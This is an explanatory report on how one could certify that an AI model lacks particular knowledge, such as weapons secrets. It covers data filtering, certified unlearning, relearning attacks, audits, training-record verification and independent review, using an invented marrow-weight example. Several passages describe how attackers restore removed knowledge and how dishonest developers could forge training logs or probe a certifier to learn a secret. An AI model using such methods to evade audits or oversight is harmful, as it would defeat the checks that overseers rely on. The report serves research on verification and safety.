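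To support the first claim for the Nether Wickle marrow, the developer would need an inventory of every training file, a filter that searched those files for the marrow's 1911 weight, and a log of what the model trained on and when. It would also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. An outsider could sign each checkpoint's fingerprint the day it was saved, so that nobody could substitute another file later. For the second claim, the log would also have to cover the removal, and somebody would have to show that the removal procedure works. The developer can make only the second claim about a model that has already trained on the ledger.

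### Training a model without the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of their training text, then trained language models on it from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from English web pages.

The filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model picked from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into training. A small classifier could then judge the rest. In the strong version of the filter, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. The weak version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, so it dropped fewer documents from that portion. Even the most compute-intensive version increased computation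 by less than 1 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then had to fix the WMDP test, because a model can score 46 per cent on the biology questions by always choosing the longest option. Three other language models, shown only the options, all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The team removed those, leaving 868. It also made a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25 on every test.

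| Model | All biology questions | The 868 harder to guess | Options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but when they were visible it still scored about 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. The scores don't show whether it had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests, worked some answers out from general biology, or trained on documents that the filter missed. Practice on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

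The team also tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on WMDP's 24,453 biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Other researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the alternative safeguard the team tested, but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

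The papers contain the knowledge, so this attack is large-scale information injection. The result is a useful baseline for the recoverability definition because it shows how long a model that never had the knowledge takes to learn it. If an unlearned model regains the knowledge in a few hundred steps and a filtered model needs thousands to learn it, the unlearned model had evidently kept it.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. That would help a weapons laboratory, since an outsider without the archive has nothing comparable to train on.

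Filtering gave no protection when the answer was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding the rival safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, prevented this, but no model withstood further training when the abstract was also in the prompt. This matters less for the marrow certificate, which already excludes attackers who have the answer. But if the hazardous knowledge is in published papers, a filtered model with a search tool can find a paper and use it.

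The models were also weak by 2026 standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and it tested only one subject. A much more capable model might work out more of the missing material from the biology it was trained on.

### Finer filters and removable weights

Dropping whole documents also removes harmless text. In tests on a mixture of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it caught were targets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead, so it could delete the marrow's weight from a newspaper page and keep the rest. This filter removed unwanted abilities with less harm to other abilities than document filtering, and withstood hostile retraining. It also became more effective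 as models grew, though experiments have not gone beyond about 7 billion weights. Its classifier still selects tokens by subject, and these only roughly match the tokens that make a model dangerous.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, selective gradient masking. The developer sets aside some weights before training and lets labelled hazardous text change only those weights, so that deleting them later should remove what the model learned from that text. In a test on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than either of two filters, one that dropped only the biology articles and one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

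The method also worked better than filtering when some biology articles were mislabelled. Unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the weights set aside for biology, apparently because those weights already held related material. When a filter misses a biology document, that document trains the whole model.

A weapons laboratory could use such a method to train one model on its archive and delete the reserved weights before the model left the building. It would have to decide to do this before training, and the deletion would probably also remove much of the general physics the model had learned from the archive, because that would be in the same weights.

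### How far removal guarantees reach

If the data is already in the model, the developer needs a removal procedure, ideally one with a proof. Early methods that satisfied the certified-removal formula worked only for very simple models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee that makes no assumption about the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. One version of their method has four steps:

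1. Shrink the weights, if necessary, until their overall size is within a fixed limit.
2. Take a training step on the retained data, with a limit on how much it can change the weights, and add random noise to every weight.
3. Repeat the second step until the noise is enough for the guarantee.
4. Train normally on the retained data to restore accuracy.

Consider two models, one that saw the ledger and one that did not. The first step limits how far apart they can be, and the noise then blurs the difference until the result hardly depends on which model the procedure started from. Later training can't bring the ledger back because it uses only retained data. In the simplest case, the noise must have this variance:

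σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (*C*₀ + *C*₁γ*T*)² / (ε²*T*)

- *T* is the number of noisy steps.
- *C*₀ is the limit on the overall size of the weights, and *C*₁ is the limit on the change that each training step asks for.
- γ is the learning rate, which scales every change.
- ε and δ are the two allowances in the certified-removal formula.

Koloskova and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001. If a model retrained without the ledger would output the marrow's weight 5 per cent of the time, this guarantee allows up to 13.6 per cent after removal. The marrow certificate allows at most 7 per cent, which would require an ε of about 0.34 and about three times as much noise.

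The networks were tiny, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. On a standard set of small pictures, the method reached 30 per cent accuracy in half the time that retraining took. The advantage was smaller at 50 per cent accuracy, where the method needed 23 passes through the data and retraining needed 30. In a third experiment, the team attached a small new network to a larger one that had trained only on public pictures, and removed data from the new part. On pictures in 100 classes, the method reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes, and retraining took 34.

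Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to scale. It adds noise to every weight, so with the same limits the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 20,000 weights to 70 billion would increase it by a factor of about 1,900. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, describe a severe loss of accuracy in such methods and reduce it by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. They prove that the guarantee stays the same, but test the method only on image classifiers.

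### When a certified method fails

A proof applies only where its assumptions hold. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets and found that one family of methods failed to remove the requested data despite formal certification. These methods use the curvature of the loss to calculate how the weights would have differed without the data, then adjust the weights in one step.

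An audit published a month later suggests a reason. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested a method of this kind whose proof requires a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, whereas a neural network's loss has many separate valleys. They trained an image classifier repeatedly, each time including a random half of the candidate data, and then ran the method to remove it. They could guess from the result which half the model had seen, well enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the method's true ε was at least 142.5. Even a guarantee with an ε of 10 would allow an adversary to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one almost every time.

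Two certified methods whose assumptions held, including one from Koloskova and colleagues, passed the same audit. But Koloskova's method passed even when the auditors set it to guarantee an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit misses much of what remains. A failure in this audit is therefore much more informative than a pass. The audit also assumes that δ is zero, while the published guarantees allow a small δ.

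The two audits disagree about continuing to train on the retained data. Ye and colleagues report that methods based on such training can work, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that ε was at least 81.5 for this approach on the image classifier. Results also varied with the data. Training a model to do badly on the forget set, then repairing it on the retained data, gave a lower limit on ε of 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays and 79.5 on the pictures. A standard would therefore have to specify the kind of model and data and require the procedure to be tested on them, rather than approve a procedure by name alone. The audit of the curvature method took 60 rounds of training and removal, which would be too expensive for a frontier model.

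*The Unseen Threat* (2026) shows that slightly altered inputs can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, even when the removal was validly certified. That is a problem for certifying that no trace of the data remains, but a distinguishable model may still be unable to output the marrow's weight.

### Removal without the retained data

Koloskova and colleagues' method needs the retained data, which someone who has only downloaded a model rarely has. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that for some kinds of model, no procedure that has only the trained model and the data to forget can match retraining.

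The village ledger can illustrate the argument. Suppose a simple model stores only the heaviest winning weight in its training data. One ledger lists winners of 49, 48 and 31 pounds, and another lists 49, 36 and 31. Both produce the same model, which stores 49. If someone asks for the 49-pound marrow to be removed, retraining without it would give 48 for the first ledger and 36 for the second. A removal procedure given only the model and the request would have the same inputs in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

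Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on ε. For one standard type of linear classifier, no finite ε covers every dataset and request unless the procedure is allowed to return a useless model. They also calculate that a simple classifier that normally keeps one boundary point must store roughly *m* times as much information about the training data to handle up to *m* deletions. In extreme cases, a model must store the whole dataset.

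These proofs cover simple models, so they don't establish that removal from a language model is impossible. They also concern matching a model retrained without the data. Erasing the 49 from the model in the example would remove the fact, but it wouldn't supply the value a retrained model would have in its place. The proofs are therefore a serious obstacle to certifying that a model matches a retrained one, but less of an obstacle to certifying that an attacker can't recover a fact. A developer who may need to remove data later should keep the rest of the training set, or a checkpoint from before the sensitive data went in.

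### Who can trust the records?

A laboratory checking its own model mainly has to worry about mistakes in its training records, while outsiders also have to worry that the laboratory is lying. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Thudi and colleagues argued that an outsider can audit only the unlearning procedure. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds that even retraining from scratch doesn't prove removal to someone who didn't observe it. The paper proposes building evidence of removal into the method, but the team has so far tested for leaks only with certain attacks that query the model.

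Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) point out in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that a dishonest model owner can falsify evidence of removal, and that a curious auditor can learn private details of the training data even with limited access. They find no agreed scheme for auditing unlearning.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove what data a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the paper combines checks that require less.

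In one check, the developer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset before training and uses it to set both the random starting weights and the order in which documents arrive. If the village's ledger was in the dataset and the developer later strikes it from the list, the fingerprint changes and produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints. According to Choi and colleagues, this rules out the kind of forged log that could otherwise hide a document's use.

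A second check works because a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a small sample of documents to see whether the model trained on them at the point the transcript indicates. If the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, these new checks cost about 1.3 per cent as much as the original training, or $1.3 million for a $100 million run.

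The verifier also repeats the training between some pairs of checkpoints and compares the results, which takes much more computation. If a developer has tampered with one stretch and the verifier picks stretches at random, the chance of catching the tampering equals the share of the training that the verifier repeats.

Together these checks caught several kinds of forgery in experiments on GPT-2, and the memorisation effect also appeared in models with up to a billion weights. Their main weakness is secret additions. A company could declare a dataset without the ledger, use the order that follows from it, and secretly add the ledger to one batch. Repeating that stretch of training might reveal the addition, but small differences in hardware mean that two honest runs never match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet catch small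 additions. The smallest they tested was 5 per cent of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens, while a page of the ledger would be a few hundred tokens.

Unlike an ordinary verifier, a certifier knows what to look for, so it could test every checkpoint on the target documents for a sudden improvement. Since the improvement fades, this could reveal something the finished model no longer shows. It would probably work better for a large archive than for one page, because the signal from a single document is weak.

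The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data and nobody can list that data beforehand. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and access to the data, weights and code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a similar check using encrypted checkpoints, warns that companies may refuse to share these for commercial reasons. For a weapons archive, the verifier would need clearance for everything in it. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. They call their methods an opening proposal and don't claim provable security.

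### What accurate records can't rule out

Honest records can still support a false claim if the filter missed something. A filter that catches 98 per cent of target documents would leave 2,000 of every 100,000 in the training set. The results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a few missed documents do not necessarily teach a model much, but a weapons laboratory may be concerned about a single number in one report. The laboratory could test its filter by planting documents in the raw data and counting how many get through. The planted documents should include paraphrases and translations, which a list of English terms would tend to miss. For classified data, the list of terms would also have to be secret.

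Records may also cover only part of a model's history. A laboratory that starts with a company's model can document its own training, but depends on the company for records of earlier training. If someone had leaked a secret onto the public web, the model could have learned it during that earlier training.

An inventory also cannot rule out information that a model derives, as the retrained marrow model does by adding 5 to 38. A government that wants to know what an attacker could learn from a model would therefore still need to test it.

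Good records would make those tests more useful. Suppose an unlearned model has a 50 per cent chance of still holding a secret, while another model has a 2 per cent chance, based on its records and filter checks. Testers who detect 72 per cent of secrets examine both and find nothing. The chance falls to 22 per cent for the unlearned model and about 0.6 per cent for the other. The second figure is low enough to certify the model if a leak would be ten times as bad as losing a clean model, but too high if it would be a thousand times as bad.

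## Who would review the evidence, and how would it become a verdict?

Testers, auditors and record-keepers can each report their findings, but someone has to weigh the findings together and sign the verdict. Outsiders have little reason to trust a verdict signed by someone who works for the developer, but an independent reviewer may have no right to see the weights or the secret. No existing body combines the authority, access and security clearances the job needs, though other industries have built parts of the arrangement.

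### What makes a reviewer independent

Independence depends on who pays the reviewer, who chooses the tests, who may publish the results and who answers for a mistake.

A certifier paid by the developer can lose a client by raising a false alarm, because the developer can go elsewhere. It may lose nothing from a false clearance, since a leak can take years to come to light and is hard to trace to one model. The certifier therefore has an incentive to set a more lenient pass mark than the harm to the public justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for the leading AI companies and cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and standard contracts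 would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

The developer shouldn't choose or watch the tests, since it could then prepare the model for them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The right to publish matters because a developer who can withhold a failed review can commission more until it gets a pass. At present, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential information. A fairer rule would let the developer correct factual errors but not change the conclusion. If the target is secret, the public might see only the verdict, while a regulator or an oversight board with security clearance reads the full report.

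Someone also has to be accountable for errors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation would hurt a private firm, but a government laboratory that certifies its own model has no accreditation to revoke. At a minimum, the official who signs the certification should be accountable to someone outside the laboratory for a leak.

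### How security certification divides the work

Governments already certify products that have to protect secrets. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The Common Criteria are an international standard for security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under both standards, one group tests a product and another certifies it.

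| Role | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria in the US | Certificate of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter writes the requirements | NIST | An international group of governments, with US requirements for each type of product | Nobody yet |
| Laboratory tests the product | A laboratory that the manufacturer hires | A laboratory that the manufacturer hires | Red teams and auditors |
| Certifier reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate | A joint US and Canadian programme | A programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody yet |
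| Accreditor checks that the laboratory is competent | A NIST programme | The same NIST programme | Nobody yet |

The manufacturer pays the laboratory in both schemes, which gives the laboratory a financial conflict of interest. Both schemes limit this conflict by having a government certifier review the laboratory's work and by giving an accreditor the power to end its business. NIST takes part in three of the four roles for cryptographic modules, but it publishes the requirements and doesn't run the tests, so outsiders can check much of what it does.

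The Common Criteria also include a scale for rating attackers. Examiners assign points to an attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total indicates how capable an attacker would have to be, and the certificate can state what level of attacker the product should resist. A certificate of absence could use much the same scale, counting computing power as equipment and related documents as inside knowledge.

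Even well-established certification schemes sometimes approve flawed products. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a widely used software library in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys, so that an attacker could calculate some private keys from public ones. Products containing the library had passed certification under both the Common Criteria and the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The flaw forced Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

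### How much access reviewers need

AI has nothing as developed as these schemes. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers. They usually tested a model once, and companies often updated it afterwards without offering it for another test. Standards were at an early stage, contracts were mostly confidential, and companies and evaluators usually didn't publish a substantial threat model. Evaluators also relied on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money.

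Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit can be trusted. Each level includes all the access granted at lower levels.

| Level | Time | Access to models and training | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions and answers, token probabilities, and the option to turn safety filters off | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
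| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals, samples of training logs and part of the training data | Accredited organisations | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full white-box access to all models, the training data and cryptographic records of training | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement and perhaps security clearances | Several million dollars a year |

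Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes but may miss deliberate deception. AAL-3 audits should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 audits should expose even a well-funded company determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought early investment might make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible during 2027.

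A certificate of absence doesn't match any one level, because the levels describe audits of whole companies and a certificate covers one model file. AAL-1 might support a promise about what people can get from a model through a website. If the attacker will have the weights, testers must be able to retrain the model and read its internal activity, which requires the white-box access of AAL-3. They don't need years of access to the company's other models and internal decisions. A weapons laboratory that has honestly tried to remove the knowledge from its own model could therefore give testers AAL-3 access to that model for a review lasting months.

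A regulator that suspects a developer of forging its training records would need the safeguards of AAL-4, as would a government that wants proof that a rival country's model never trained on certain data. Security clearances also appear only at AAL-4, but a certificate about classified knowledge would need cleared reviewers even if the developer is honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* focuses on companies that keep their weights private, and only part of it applies to published models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run white-box tests without permission. But a certifier needs that access before the release, when a bad result can still stop it.

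### What the US government tests

The US government has had better access than most outside evaluators. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the last three agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

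Developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which a certifier would also want. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. These arrangements would be useful for certification, but the evaluations measure what models can do and don't try to establish that knowledge is absent.

The government's arrangements have changed since May. An executive order of 2 June created a separate process for testing how well models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by early August and that companies take part voluntarily. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an NSA official described the agency's role in the programme later that month but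 did not say which companies had joined.

Outsiders can't judge the White House framework for testing AI models because the government has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

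At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitment.

CAISI has become less independent. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British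 counterpart's. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

Anyone certifying that a model lacks specific knowledge would need protection from both kinds of pressure. A government may want a company's model released quickly, and in the classified-data case the government may have trained the model itself.

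### Secrets on both sides

A reviewer can't write good questions about a nuclear secret, or recognise a right answer, without knowing the secret. The agency that holds it won't share it with an AI company, and the company won't give its weights to just anyone. A public test can't solve this problem, because asking whether a component is 43 millimetres thick may give the answer away, and even asking how thick it is shows that the measurement matters.

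The simplest solution is to review the model where the secret information is kept. A model that a weapons laboratory has trained on its own archive is already in a secure building. A company could send a commercial model to such a building, as OpenAI did when it moved its model's weights to Los Alamos. Reviewers with clearances could then question the model, retrain it and examine its activity on machines that neither the company nor the public can access.

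Few people are likely to have both the clearance and the skill to attack a model, but two groups could share the work. Specialists without clearances could develop their attacks on practice models that hold harmless planted facts, such as marrow weights, then give the software to cleared staff, who would run it on the real model and score the answers. This would also keep the held-back answers from the people who design the attacks. But adaptive red-teaming requires studying how a particular model responds, so at least some of the cleared staff would have to be able to change the attacks themselves.

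The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

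This would work less well for a model that the government trained. The three nuclear weapons laboratories are federally funded research centres, so the developer would belong to the same category as the reviewer. Los Alamos could ask Livermore to check its model, but both answer to the NNSA and contributed to the joint model described earlier. A centre with a different sponsor would be more independent, though its staff would need access to the weapons data.

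The alternative is a test in which neither side sees the other's secret. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data across organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work should allow rigorous evaluation when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The project will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse information without seeing or obtaining a copy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST's announcement describes planned research and gives no results.

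One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Both sides check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The agency then sends in its encrypted questions and answers, and the company sends in its weights. The program runs the questions through the model, scores its answers and releases only the total. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft this way on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

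If this works at full scale, an agency could run a secret benchmark on a company's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. It could even run a relearning test if it wrote the whole procedure in advance. The testers still couldn't see why an attack had failed and try another, so the method suits fixed tests much better than adaptive ones. The agency would also have to trust the chip, and a weapons laboratory may be unwilling to send its secrets to a company's data centre in any form.

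The verdict can also leak the secret. Suppose a dishonest developer wants to learn the marrow's weight, which is between 30 and 49 pounds, and the certifier fails any model that names the right weight more than 7 per cent of the time. The developer trains a model to name only weights from 30 to 39, each equally often. If the right weight were in that range, the model would name it 10 per cent of the time and fail. The marrow weighed 43 pounds, so the model is never right and passes, and the developer learns that the weight is at least 40. By halving the remaining range each time, the developer can find the weight with at most five submissions. The certifier therefore has to limit how often developers can resubmit, even if the enclave works perfectly.

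### Building a safety case

A reviewer who has all the evidence still needs a way to combine it. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The developer normally writes it, and the reviewer looks for faults.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible arguments that an AI system is safe into several types. The simplest is the inability argument, that the system couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. Other arguments apply to systems that could cause harm, and are based on the controls around the system or its good behaviour. A certificate of absence is a narrow inability argument, about one body of knowledge instead of everything a model might do.

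*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for hacking. It starts with the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by arguing that the tasks are harder than a real attack, so a model's failure on them proves little.

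A safety case for the marrow certificate might look like this. All the findings are invented, and the last column gives the Records Board's estimate of the chance that each claim is false.

| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners recognise any answer that reveals the weight | Two examiners marked 500 sample answers separately and disagreed on two | Both could miss an indirect answer, such as "three stone one" | 1% |
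| The reference model never had the fact | The developer saved it before training on the ledger, and an outsider signed its fingerprint that day | An old newspaper in the earlier training data may have printed the weight | 1% |
| The model can't work out the weight from other facts | A search of the retained documents found no other figures that would give it | The search may have missed a document | 2% |
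| The attacks failed because the fact is gone **(weakest link)** | Red teams and interpretability auditors found nothing, after finding 19 of 20 planted facts in practice models | They missed one planted fact, so they could have missed this one | 18% |
| The file that people use is the file that the Board tested | The fingerprints match | Someone could swap the file later, but any user can check the fingerprint | Under 0.1% |

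If the combined teams find 19 of 20 planted facts, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that they detect at least 78 per cent of such facts. If they detect only 78 per cent, and the unlearning method fails half the time, a model in which they find nothing still has about an 18 per cent chance of holding the weight.

The certificate can be wrong only if at least one of the five claims is false, so the total doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts, or about 22 per cent. If a leak would be ten times as bad as losing a clean model, the Board can sign only when the chance of error is below about 9 per cent, so with a bound of 22 per cent it should refuse.

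The table also shows where more work would help. Even if the Board removed all doubt about the other four claims, the weakest claim would still leave 18 per cent. The Board needs to reduce that to 5 per cent, which the testers could justify by finding all of about 56 planted facts. Evidence that the unlearning method failed only 15 per cent of the time would also help, because the present test results would then leave less than 4 per cent doubt.

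Several pieces of evidence for the *same* claim combine differently. Suppose red teams miss 30 per cent of planted facts and interpretability auditors miss 40 per cent. Both will miss 12 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 30 per cent if their misses overlap. The Board measured how many planted facts the two groups found between them, so it did not have to guess the overlap.

The case depends on the accuracy of its estimates. The doubts about the first three claims are judgements, and another reviewer might put 5 per cent where the Board put 1. Planted facts may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make 18 per cent too low. Still, a written case lets a second reviewer dispute one number without rejecting the whole verdict. Someone independent of the developer should be responsible for adding rebuttals.

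### When a certificate lapses

The marrow certificate already lapses on a fixed date, or as soon as anyone changes the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit also list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The Board's certificate would then lapse if, for example, someone found the 1911 weight in the reference model's training data.

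A certificate would most likely fail because someone found a better attack. FIPS 140-3 certificates normally last five years, which would be far too long for a certificate of unlearning. Researchers published the RMU method in 2024, and Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge it had hidden the same year.

The certifier should keep the certified weights, the reference model, the practice models and the held-back questions. When someone publishes a new attack, the certifier can try it first on the practice models. If the attack finds planted facts that earlier testers missed, the old detection rate is no longer reliable for that kind of unlearning, and every model whose certificate relied on that rate needs to be tested again.

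What happens after a certificate is withdrawn depends on where the weights are. If the model is on a laboratory's ordinary network, staff can move it back to the classified one and check who has used it. Estonia could renew the certificates on its identity cards remotely, but nobody can recall published weights. Everyone holding a copy would also learn from the withdrawal announcement that the secret may still be in it.

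An expiry date gives little protection in that case, because a downloaded model keeps working after the certificate lapses. The test before release therefore has to allow for later attackers. If the cost of an attack halves every year, one that costs £80,000 today will cost £10,000 in three years, so testers who want to cover those three years need eight times the attacker's present budget. This larger budget accounts only for known attacks becoming cheaper. A weapon design can stay sensitive for decades, and today's testers can't try methods that haven't been invented yet, whatever their budget.

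## Why has no standards body written such a standard?

Standards bodies have published or begun plenty of related work on AI testing, privacy and data deletion, but none of it sets out what evidence would show that a model lacks specific knowledge. Anyone who certified this today would have to invent the criteria. Standards bodies seldom explain why they haven't written a standard, so the reasons for this gap are partly guesswork.

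### Related standards and drafts

The US standards agency NIST defines *machine unlearning* in its glossary as a technique for removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model, for example to remove unwanted knowledge or to honour a person's request to remove their records. This definition equates removing data with removing knowledge, although a model can lose one and keep the other. The entry includes no test of whether the technique has worked.

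NIST's other AI documents cover testing and risk in general. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about running benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It has also published statistical methods for analysing benchmark scores. An earlier draft, listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models.

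ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write AI standards together. Four of their projects come close to the subject:

- ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 will give guidance on red-teaming AI systems of any type, including how to plan the tests and report the findings. The project was registered in April 2025 and was still at an early stage in March 2026.
- ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 will cover the quality and safety of systems that answer written prompts with text. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026.
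- ISO/IEC TS 25569 will explain how to de-identify the data used in machine learning, so that it no longer points to particular people. It had also reached a working-group draft by June 2026.
- ISO/IEC 27091 gives organisations guidance on privacy risks throughout an AI system's life. It reached the formal approval stage in July 2026.

None of the four scope statements mentions checking whether a trained model has lost something. The red-teaming guide could supply part of the method, but guidance on running an exercise doesn't determine how many failed attacks are enough. According to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, two other parts of the 42119 series, on testing techniques and on verification, have reached the publication stage. Those parts cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. CEN's draft *prEN ISO/IEC 27555* gives guidelines for setting up policies on deleting personal information.

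A search for an IEEE standard on unlearning found only related work, such as a recommended practice on privacy and security in federated training (IEEE, 2024). The three US weapons laboratories use federated training for their joint model.

This inventory is incomplete. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe, the United Nations body ITU-T and China's TC260 also write standards, and any of them could have relevant work in progress. A weapons agency could have a classified standard. But in 2026 Tang and colleagues found no agreed scheme for auditing unlearning, so a public standard would have to be very new or very obscure.

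### The European test for personal data in a model

The closest thing to an official test comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous after training. The answer matters because the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

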